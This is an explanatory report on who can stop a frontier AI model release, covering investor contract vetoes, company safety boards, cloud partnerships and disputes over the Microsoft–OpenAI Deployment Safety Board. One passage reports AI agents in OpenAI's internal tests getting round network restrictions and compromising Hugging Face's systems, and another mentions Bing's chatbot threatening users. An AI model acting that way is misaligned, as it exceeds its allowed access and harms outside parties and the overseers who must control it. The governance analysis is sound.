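# Who can stop a frontier AI model release: investors' vetoes and internal safety boards compared

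## What it means to hold a veto over a model release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company decides for itself when to release a model, which means making it available to the public or to selected customers. A veto is the right to block a release that others have approved. Investors may hold one through their contracts with the company, and internal safety bodies may hold one through the company's charter or internal rules.

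Both releasing a model and delaying it carry risks. OpenAI tests its models for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

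### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that developers typically test during training, before deployment and after it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds that developers usually apply in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If so, the developer asks whether the model is acceptable to deploy, or to train further, with safeguards in place.

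The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, which it defines as risks of death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff run automated tests in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it, and compare its scores with preset levels. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a staff body that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper checks, such as laboratory studies. In biology, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI reserves "Critical" for abilities that open an unprecedented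 route to severe harm.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. Staff therefore write a second report on how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The SAG may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend further safeguards or narrower conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board of directors may reverse the decision.

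A company can release a model gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment. A safety review takes place before a model moves to the next stage. External deployment can begin with customers whose identity the company has checked and then widen to general access.

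A right to stop a release does not cover what a model does inside the company, where harm can begin. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This could happen without anyone approving a release. OpenAI does have an approval step for internal use. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the company may approve continued development and internal use where it judges the remaining risk acceptable. A company can also delay training and pause releases at the same time. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*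 that Amodei announced the training delay on the same day as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

### The bodies around the chief executive

Management runs the company and has the staff, the test results and, at OpenAI, the power to decide on a release. Some developers put a committee of executives in charge of safety reviews, but this does not guarantee that any one person is responsible for a given risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 90% for having such a committee and 0% for naming an owner for each risk.

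The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors meet only periodically and rely on management for information, so a board often delegates a specialised subject to a small committee. The committee has only the powers that the board, the charter or an outside agreement gives it, which can range from reading reports to blocking a launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is at the strong end of that range, at least on paper, because a memorandum with California's attorney general gives it authority to halt a release.

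Shareholders elect the board, but their votes need not be proportional to their equity. Mint's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* describes how founders keep control with a minority of the equity by holding shares that carry extra votes. At SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, such shares carry ten times the votes of ordinary ones. An investor who cannot outvote the founder may negotiate protective provisions, which are clauses that forbid the company from taking specified actions without that investor's consent.

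An AI company may have a nonprofit parent, an organisation without owners that controls a for-profit business. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Anthropic has no such parent, but a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of its board.

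Both companies are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. It is easy to take that label for a safety check. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by a venture capital fund, explains why it is a weak one under the law of Delaware, which governs many American companies:

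- Courts ask whether directors considered the public benefit and do not ask whether they weighed it correctly.
- Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, can sue over the balance. The public cannot.
- A successful suit can bring an order to change course but no damages.
- The company must report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, and it may keep the report private.

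According to Variant, no court has held a company to its stated mission in the fifteen years since the first public benefit corporation statute. The legal form also doesn't require anyone's approval before a product launch, so any veto over a release must come from some other document.

### Being told, being asked, having to agree, and dismissing the boss

Discussions of oversight often run together four powers that differ a good deal in strength.

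- To be informed is to learn of a matter without a say in it: OpenAI's leaders brief a board committee on safety evaluations for major releases, under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.
- To be consulted is to give advice that the decision-maker may ignore: OpenAI's leaders can decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster".
- To have a right of consent is to be someone without whose agreement nothing goes ahead: before a rocket launch, in an example from Rosenbacke and colleagues, the controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket.
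- To have a power of removal is to be able to replace the person who decides: OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

Only a right of consent is a full veto. Variant warns company founders against accepting a right of consultation instead, because a company can listen to objections and release the model anyway. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, raised the same objection to a plan under which American officials would have examined new models before release but not necessarily been able to block them. She is right that such a review cannot stop a launch by itself, though a reviewer who is allowed to publish findings or issue warnings can make the launch harder to defend.

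A power to reverse a decision is similar to a consent requirement, but it lets a launch go ahead unless directors intervene, while a consent requirement blocks the launch until consent is given. OpenAI's board has had a power to reverse decisions since December 2023, when the company announced that directors could hold back a model its executives considered safe, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* reports. To stop a release, the directors have to notice the problem, agree among themselves and act before the launch date.

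Removing the chief executive is a poor way to delay one product. Directors who want six more weeks of testing would have to dismiss the head of the company, and the successor might release the same model. The fight also draws in investors and employees who may have had no view on the model. Altman was back within days of his dismissal, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had used this power, the largest they had, left the board. Accounts of their motive differ, so the case is not a clean test of a safety veto. Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, while EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a summary of a legal paper by its own authors, describes the motive as apparently in part about safety. The threat of dismissal may still make a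 chief executive listen to directors earlier, though less so after Altman's return.

### Four questions for any veto holder

To tell whether an investor or a safety body can stop a release in practice, it helps to ask who has the legal right to stop it, who has the information needed to use that right, whose interests the holder serves, and whether anyone has ever used the right. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that people control a system only if they have information, authority, independence and time.

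The strength of a legal right to stop a release depends on its wording and on the document that contains it. A board can rewrite its own policies, whereas changing a charter takes a shareholder vote, and Variant notes that under Delaware law a company cannot amend its charter to remove the rights of a class of shares unless that class agrees. Safety policies are easier to change, and all twelve company policies in METR's comparison provide for their own updating. OpenAI planned in 2023 to release only models that it rated "medium" or "low" for risk. Its 2025 text dropped those two ratings and allowed the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards. That text also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.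 According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A right can also outlast the people who hold it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with authority over the brand's social mission. According to Variant, their veto held for twenty-five years, until Unilever spun the business off and the new company removed them. According to a summary on EIN Presswire, the veto had already failed in 2022, while the directors still had their seats, when Unilever overrode them by giving an Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. The directors had tried to end those sales.

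A veto is useless if its holder learns of the danger too late or not at all. The tests take place inside the company, and at OpenAI the leaders who brief the board committee are the same ones whose decision it checks. Management may not know of the danger either. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, so even a committee with a full legal right to block a release would have had little to act on in June. Timing matters most when a release cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so a later order to withdraw the model achieves little.

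An investor profits from sales and bears part of the cost of a delay. A strategic investor, one that is also the company's cloud supplier, distributor, customer or competitor, may have other reasons, not necessarily related to safety, to want an earlier or later launch. Nonprofit control does not remove the financial incentive. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth around $130 billion, according to Variant. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law interviewed by Stokel-Walker, said of directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

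The usual remedy is independence. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want overseers who make binding decisions, choose their own members and have funding the company cannot take back. They sit on such a body, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The Ben & Jerry's paper warns, however, that guardians who answer to nobody and have nothing at stake can do too much as well as too little, and may damage both the investors and the mission. That is a serious objection to unlimited power over a company, but it has less force against a right to hold one model until it passes a stated test.

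Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They also caution against using the number of stops as a score, because the number of decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed, is more informative. A veto with no recorded use may therefore be ineffective, or it may prompt managers to fix problems before they ask for approval. Outsiders seldom see the minutes, drafts and correspondence needed to tell which is true.

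Companies publish few of the relevant contracts and almost no board minutes. Aprill points out that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires so little disclosure, and Variant notes that the agreement behind Anthropic's trust, including the share of votes needed to change it, is unpublished. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions but reserves the right to redact or summarise them. A charter or signed memorandum can establish that a right exists, but evidence of whether anyone invoked it, and what the holder knew at the time, often has to come from court testimony or press reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources with an interest in the story.

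## What investors' contracts let them block

Frontier developers keep most of their investment contracts private, but the templates American venture lawyers usually work from are public. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body for venture investors, publishes them on its *Model Legal Documents* page, where it presents them as the industry's norm but warns that each is only a starting point. An investor's power to block a decision comes mainly from the charter, which sets out the rights of each class of shares. A separate investors' rights agreement covers matters such as access to information and the right to buy into later funding rounds.

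### What the standard charter covers

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which ranks ahead of the founders' and employees' common stock when someone buys the company or it closes down. The September 2023 edition of NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* contains a list of protective provisions. Without the preferred holders' consent, the company may not:

- dissolve, merge or sell itself;
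- change its charter or bylaws, or, in a milder version, change them in a way that harms the preferred stock;
- issue shares that rank equal to or above the existing preferred stock;
- pay dividends or buy back shares, with exceptions such as buying out departing employees at the original price;
- adopt or enlarge a share plan for employees;
- borrow above an agreed sum;
- issue cryptocurrency or other digital tokens;
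- set up a partly owned subsidiary, or sell or exclusively license substantially all of a subsidiary's assets;
- change the number of directors.

Several of these items are optional. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, the list tends to be short in a company's first funding rounds and grow in later ones, and companies sometimes split it so that different series of preferred stock vote separately. NVCA (2025) has since announced revised documents, and the changes include terms for financings paid in instalments.

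Before the company takes an action that the contract restricts, holders of enough preferred stock must consent in writing or by a vote. NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) sets the threshold at a majority of the preferred stock or another percentage that the parties choose. If they choose 60%, an investor with more than 40% of the preferred stock can block a sale alone, while one with 10% needs other holders to object too. For some actions, the company can get its board's approval instead. A typical clause in Law Insider's *Matters Requiring Investor Director Approval* requires that this approval include a majority of the directors the preferred holders elected.

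An investor cannot claim a veto that the documents leave out. The special rights of preferred stock must be stated clearly, and courts will not presume them, according to Business Law Today. In a 2019 case that NVCA cites, a Delaware court found that a company's protective provisions did not cover a merger that converted its preferred stock into common stock of a new holding company.

Even a clear veto may not undo what a company has already done. In 2010 the same court refused to cancel promissory notes that ION Geophysical had issued without the consent its charter required. It reasoned that damages could compensate the investor, while cancelling the notes might have made the company insolvent. The NVCA charter now offers an optional phrase that makes any unapproved act void from the start. That helps with a share issue, which a court can reverse, but it would do little about a model that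 thousands of customers had already used. An investor with a veto over releases would therefore need a court order before the launch date.

### One model release, clause by clause

Suppose a developer plans to sell access to a new model, but investors with 80% of its preferred stock think the safeguards are too weak. The company owns the model, has already paid for the servers and will let any customer use the model for a fee. It isn't merging, borrowing, issuing shares, paying dividends or changing its charter or board, so none of the standard investor vetoes applies. The investors may object and vote for other directors at the next opportunity, but the company does not need their consent to launch.

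Investors may not know there is anything to object to. Their information rights normally cover financial and operational data, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody. Safety test results do not obviously fall into either category. An investor with a board observer can learn more, but only what management tells the directors.

A different launch plan could bring one of the clauses into play:

- The company keeps its models in a subsidiary, and the subsidiary gives one distributor an exclusive licence. If the models are substantially all that the subsidiary owns, the licence needs consent.
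- The company launches abroad through a subsidiary that it shares with a local partner. Setting up that subsidiary needs consent.
- The launch requires more servers, and the company wants to borrow $5 billion to pay for them. If that takes it over its debt limit, the loan needs consent, though some charters accept the approval of the investors' directors instead.
- The company raises the $5 billion by selling new preferred stock that ranks equal to the old. The sale needs consent too.

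In each of these cases, the investors can block the transaction but not the model's release. The company could still drop the exclusivity and offer the same model to everyone, or launch it to fewer customers on the servers it already has.

The standard charter's list does not include the annual budget, but an investor could negotiate a rule that the budget needs the votes of its own directors. Those directors could then withhold money for the launch, although a finished model may need little further spending. The investors' rights agreement can also list actions that need approval from the investors' directors. A restriction there on licensing technology or entering a new line of business might cover a model release, depending on its wording and on any exception for ordinary sales.

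The most useful of these indirect powers is probably the power to block new shares. A developer that spends faster than it earns has to keep raising money, and its existing investors could refuse to approve new shares unless it delays a release. But this only works when the company is short of cash, and blocking the funding would reduce the value of the investors' own stake.

An investor can ask for a direct veto over a model's release. Variant suggests that the clause name its trigger, such as a defined risk threshold, so that a court can tell whether the model crossed it and whether the company released the model anyway. If a frontier model counted as critical technology, a foreign investor that asked for a say over its release could bring the whole deal under American review of foreign investment. The NVCA's investors' rights agreement contains optional terms for investments that may fall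 under this review, and the rights flagged there include involvement in decisions on the "use, development, acquisition or release" of critical technology.

A negotiated veto might not last, either. Rights under the investors' rights agreement typically end when a company lists on a stock exchange, as Nixon Peabody notes, and the charter's protective provisions apply only while enough preferred stock remains outstanding. This matters now for Anthropic, which Variant describes as preparing to go public.

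### AI founders are gaining vetoes of their own

The standard terms no longer describe deals for the most sought-after AI companies, because investors compete so hard for a share in these companies that founders can dictate terms. According to *When Everyone Wants In*, an analysis by Goodwin, a law firm that works on such deals, founders now ask for several forms of control at once and in earlier funding rounds. Their shares may carry ten votes each. They may also hold a majority of board seats and keep those seats after they stop working at the company.

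Founders are also obtaining protective provisions, attached to common stock, that can let them veto a sale, a new funding round, a material change in the company's direction, or the hiring and firing of executives. Meanwhile, investors' provisions have narrowed. One version lets investors veto a sale only if it would return less than an agreed multiple of their investment.

The Information's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, obtained what amounts to a full veto over her board in a $2 billion funding round for Thinking Machines Lab, the company she founded. The veto covers accepting a takeover offer, firing executives and setting their pay. Lawyers told the publication that this level of control was unprecedented but might be spreading, and one investor said he had seen a similar arrangement at a defence AI start-up.

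These founders' vetoes weaken the remaining ways to stop a model release, though none of them is about releases. Directors who cannot fire an executive without the founder's agreement have little leverage over the founder. Investors who have given up their say over a profitable sale have also lost a bargaining chip they might have used for other ends. Goodwin stresses that this is happening in a narrow part of the market and that investor-friendly terms remain the norm elsewhere, but that part is where new frontier developers raise their money.

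### Investors who also supply the computers

A strategic investor typically also signs a commercial agreement alongside its investment, such as a licence or a joint development project, that gives it access to the other company's technology, according to Robinson Bradshaw's *Strategic Venture Capital Handbook*. For an AI developer, the most important of these agreements concern computing. Training a model and answering users' requests both take very large numbers of specialised chips, which developers have mostly rented from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

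The fullest public account of these arrangements is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI (a reported investment of $13.75 billion) and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion). The FTC, which can compel companies to answer its questions, asked them for documents about their influence over one another's decisions, including decisions to launch or discontinue products.

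The published report describes no right to veto a release. The staff saw the contracts, so this is useful evidence that no such right existed, but it is not proof. Their documents run only to September 2024, and they did not say which company had agreed to which terms. They also redacted many passages, including the subject on which one cloud company had a right to give its partner "input".

The report mostly describes weaker kinds of influence. At least one partnership allows the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one requires the developer to give advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. It was still to receive information from OpenAI after giving up the seat, and an OpenAI spokesperson promised regular meetings with stakeholders, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety and security.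 Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

One clause comes closer to giving a partner control over a launch. It required at least one developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, and the staff concluded that the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. If the partner's engineers were not ready, the developer would have to wait or break the contract. In theory, a partner could exploit this to delay a model, though other terms may oblige it to cooperate. The clause serves a commercial purpose, early access to models, and gives a partner no reason to look for dangers in them. One cloud company described getting models and updates at the same time as others as its "core ask".

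Cloud companies learn a great deal about their partners' models. Some had rights to test or commercialise the developer's core technology. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a company in the study called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company also saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. Ordinary venture funds have no comparable access. But the report contains little information about whether cloud companies receive the results of safety tests. Engineers who know how to make a model run faster do not necessarily know whether it can help someone build a weapon.

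### Leverage through computing and hosting

A developer's need for computing gives its supplier informal power. Anthropic has reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. Switching suppliers takes a long time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way seventeen months later. Amazon and Google also design chips that they rent out only through their own clouds, so a developer that leaves has to rewrite the software that runs on them.

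A supplier that refused extra capacity could force a developer to postpone a launch or limit it to a few customers. One cloud company judged internally that building for its AI partner carried little risk, since it could resell the equipment or use it internally if the partner failed. The developer has no such fallback. The FTC staff describe no case of a cloud company withholding computers to delay its partner's model, though they raised the possibility that one might limit capacity for its partner's rivals. Suppliers have good reasons not to delay a partner's model, because they earn cloud fees and a share of the developer's revenue when the model is heavily used.

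It is unclear how far regulators will restrain such leverage. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) was unsure how much the study would matter, because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation appeared to be shifting the FTC's enforcement priorities.

Cloud companies gain another form of control when they offer other developers' models to their customers and run those models on their own machines. In October 2026, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a UK parliamentary committee how they would respond if British intelligence agencies or the country's AI Security Institute warned them of a dangerous model. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company could halt deployment or training, or decide against release, if it controlled the model. Anthropic's Lord Booth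 Smith said his company would withdraw a model if given convincing evidence. Both said their ability to switch a model off depends on who hosts it, and Duff Gordon said OpenAI does not always control models that others host.

A company that hosts a model can decline to offer it, but this blocks only one route to customers. The host can also keep the model running after the developer wants to withdraw it, unless the contract requires the host to stop. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He meant to reassure Microsoft's customers about their supply, but rights that broad also mean that OpenAI alone might not be able to take a model off the market. The developer and the host should therefore agree on who can withdraw a model before the developer hands it over.

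### Should investors have a veto?

No publicly disclosed contract gives an investor a veto over the release of a frontier model. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board has reviewed models before release, but joint review is different from an investor's right to block a release.

There is a reasonable case for giving investors a right to block a release. They could lose much of the billions of dollars they have at stake if a release led to lawsuits, a ban or a disaster. They do not report to the chief executive. A strategic investor employs people who can examine a model properly, which few outsiders can do. Investors can also sue to enforce their contracts, whereas the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission.

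The objections to a general veto right seem stronger than those to a limited one. An investor has no duty to protect the public. According to a note in the NVCA charter, shareholders may generally use their consent rights in their own economic interest, without the duties that directors owe to the company and all its shareholders. An investor can normally lose no more than it has invested, but a model that helped someone cause mass deaths would do far more harm than that. An investor could therefore rationally approve a release that was profitable on average but carried a small chance of catastrophe. If the investor's directors held the veto instead, they would be more accountable for how they used it, but they would still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

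Strategic investors also have rival products. All three cloud companies in the FTC study build their own models. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and at least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. With a general veto, such a company could block a competitor's model, citing safety, and release its own a month later. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the objection was sincere. The NVCA's investors' rights agreement likewise advises caution with strategic investors that may be competitors.

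A narrower clause would avoid some of this. It could let investors block a release only when the model had failed a named test run by an independent laboratory, and it could deny the veto to any investor that sells a competing model. Variant, itself an investor, reports that investors more readily accept someone else's veto when it covers a defined list of actions, and founders may well feel the same about investors' vetoes. But excluding competitors would rule out Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the investors best able to judge the test results.

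## Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft took part in reviewing OpenAI's models before their release, which no other investor in frontier AI is known to have done. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019, ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, and built those models into products such as its Bing search engine. From 2021 the two companies examined new models together, in a process Microsoft calls the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

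### What triggered a review and what it covered

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a statement prepared for the UK government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or any "downstream deployment", which would include use in a product such as Bing. On paper, the review therefore applied to Microsoft's launches as well as OpenAI's.

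Staff prepared detailed documents for each review, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and on OpenAI's experience of releasing models. The documents recorded how the companies had identified, measured and tried to reduce the model's risks. Where the companies thought it appropriate, their own testers attacked the model and outsiders evaluated it. The review also covered "capability discovery", which meant trying to find out what the model could do. Microsoft said several frontier models had gone through the process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

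An ordinary venture investor would see none of this. The DSB may have lacked other things, but its members probably had better information about a model's dangers than almost anyone outside the teams that built it.

Microsoft then carried out a separate review of each product, because the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on the safeguards around it. Bing Chat, a chatbot that ran partly on GPT-4, went through both stages. Microsoft and OpenAI first tested the model together. Before a limited preview, Microsoft's experts then made many rounds of attempts to get the chatbot to misbehave. Microsoft measured how often the chatbot produced harmful content or claims its sources did not support. It also added filters, released the chatbot gradually and capped the number of exchanges in a session.

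Microsoft could hold Bing back based on this second review without asking OpenAI. OpenAI had no such control over Bing, so the DSB was the obvious place for it to object to a Microsoft launch.

### Could one company block the other?

Microsoft's description of the DSB mentions review but not consent. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an online post, calls the board's details opaque, and it remains unclear who sat on the board and how it voted. If every decision needed both companies' agreement, each could veto the other's launches, and Microsoft could have stopped ChatGPT. If a majority was enough, the company with more seats could have approved its own product over its partner's objection.

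People on both sides have nevertheless described the board's approval as something a launch needed, or at least should have. A former OpenAI employee accused Microsoft of going ahead without it. Microsoft's spokesman replied that an earlier version of the board had "reviewed and approved" the first product Microsoft released with GPT-4 technology. But an expectation between partners is weaker than a contractual right. The board's consent may have been binding, but the public evidence for that is thin, and it doesn't show whether a company that ignored the board would have risked a court order or only a complaint from its partner.

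### The test in India

The most serious accusation comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. He told *The New York Times*, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing on the public in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching it more widely.

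Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this when the article appeared in June 2024. He said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with the approval of "a predecessor to the safety board". This seems to conflict with Microsoft's earlier statement to the UK government that it set up the DSB's processes in 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. Both statements could be true if the review existed from 2021 and took its later name or form only after Bing's launch.

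Kokotajlo's evidence about the test is second-hand. He was ready to give up equity worth about $1.7 million rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which is a good reason to think him sincere, but he could still be mistaken. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. It draws on insider accounts and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell his own board of directors.

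Two American lawmakers, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman that Bing had used the unreleased GPT-4 in India. They relied on press reports, so their letter is not independent evidence. The complaint came up again in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to a trial report that SarkariForms reposted, Musk's lawyer included it in a list of Altman's actions that earlier witnesses had described. These accounts may come from the same few people among OpenAI's former directors and staff. A record of which model answered the Indian users' searches would settle whether Bing had used GPT-4.

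The DSB had nothing to review if Shaw was right, but if Kokotajlo was right, it failed twice. It didn't review the test, and it then reportedly let the wider launch proceed after learning of the test. The second failure was worse, because the board couldn't have reviewed a test that nobody told it about.

A commenter on *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* claims, without giving a source, that OpenAI advised Microsoft not to launch the Bing chatbot so early, because it did not seem ready, and that Microsoft launched it anyway. If this is true, OpenAI in practice had a right to be consulted about Bing but no veto.

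### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, citing posts by Ronan Farrow about his investigation for *The New Yorker*, reports that Toner asked for the documentation and discovered that the most controversial features had not been approved.

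In Gizmodo's broader summary of the same investigation, Altman assured the directors that the safety panel had approved GPT-4 itself. The narrower version is probably more accurate, because Hagey and Farrow both describe a dispute about features, and Microsoft has said that GPT-4 did go through the review.

This claim rests largely on Toner and the documents she requested. Two journalists have reported it, but both accounts are based on her discovery. It is also unclear why the approvals were missing. The DSB might have refused the two features, still been considering them, or never received them. Only a refusal would show that the DSB was willing to reject a feature, and even that would not show that OpenAI then left the features out. Still, this is the closest thing in the public accounts to the DSB withholding its consent.

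The episode also exposes a weakness in how OpenAI's directors learned of the DSB's decisions. The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023, but on this occasion they heard about the decisions from him. Natasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in a video deposition reported by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. The companies could easily have avoided the problem by sending the DSB's written decisions straight to the directors.

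### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

The third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and one participant has testified about it under oath. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, company president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

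Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, gave a similar account in memos. According to Gizmodo's summary, he wrote that Altman had played down the need for safety approvals in a conversation with Murati, citing the company's general counsel. When Murati checked, the general counsel said he was "confused where sam got that impression". The lower-case "sam" suggests that he said this in a written message, which would be better evidence than anyone's memory of the conversation.

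Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Murati's reported testimony about what Altman told her supports part of this, but it does not establish that the model reached customers without a review. Molo put his version to David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's account was true, so his answer is not evidence for it.

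Murati is the only witness against Altman for the conversation itself. Sutskever's memos show that the story is older than the trial, but they describe her conversation, not one Sutskever had. Murati risked a perjury charge if she lied, but she also runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and testified that Altman had "undermined" her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman could have misunderstood legal advice, though the general counsel's reply makes it hard to see what that advice would have been.

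The jury found for Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The suit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle what happened in any particular review.

Whatever Altman said, the dispute shows that any board that reviews only some models needs a rule for who decides which ones. An updated version of a model that has already passed is an obvious candidate for an exemption. If the executives who want to launch it can grant that exemption, they can release it without a board vote. A better rule would send every new version to the board and let the board decide which ones to exempt.

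One advantage of a joint board is that Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, would presumably have noticed if a review had not taken place. But Microsoft would then have had to delay a product it was about to sell.

### An investor that was also a distributor

A purely financial investor gains from a launch through the value of its shares. Microsoft also earned cloud fees and, because Bing competes with Google, benefited from an early start with a better model.

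Microsoft also had reasons to be cautious. Bing carries its name, and reports that the chatbot had threatened users embarrassed the company. Since 2018 Microsoft had employed a team to attack its own AI systems, which it described as independent of the groups that build its products. In its statement to the UK government, it also supported licensing for developers of highly capable models, which would have taken some release decisions out of its hands. Microsoft evidently had people with the skill and motive to object to a bad launch, but it also had a commercial interest in Bing.

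OpenAI had reason to object to a careless Bing launch, since the public might well blame its model. But it depended on Microsoft for computing and money, and in 2023 Microsoft invested a further $10 billion. A joint review can stop a launch only if one partner is willing to cost the other money, and OpenAI was badly placed to do that. When both companies wanted to release a model, neither had a commercial reason to delay it.

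In each reported dispute, the complaint is that a product or feature went ahead, or was going ahead, without the board's approval. None is about Microsoft objecting too often, though it could also have had a reason to do so, since ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot competed for some of the same users.

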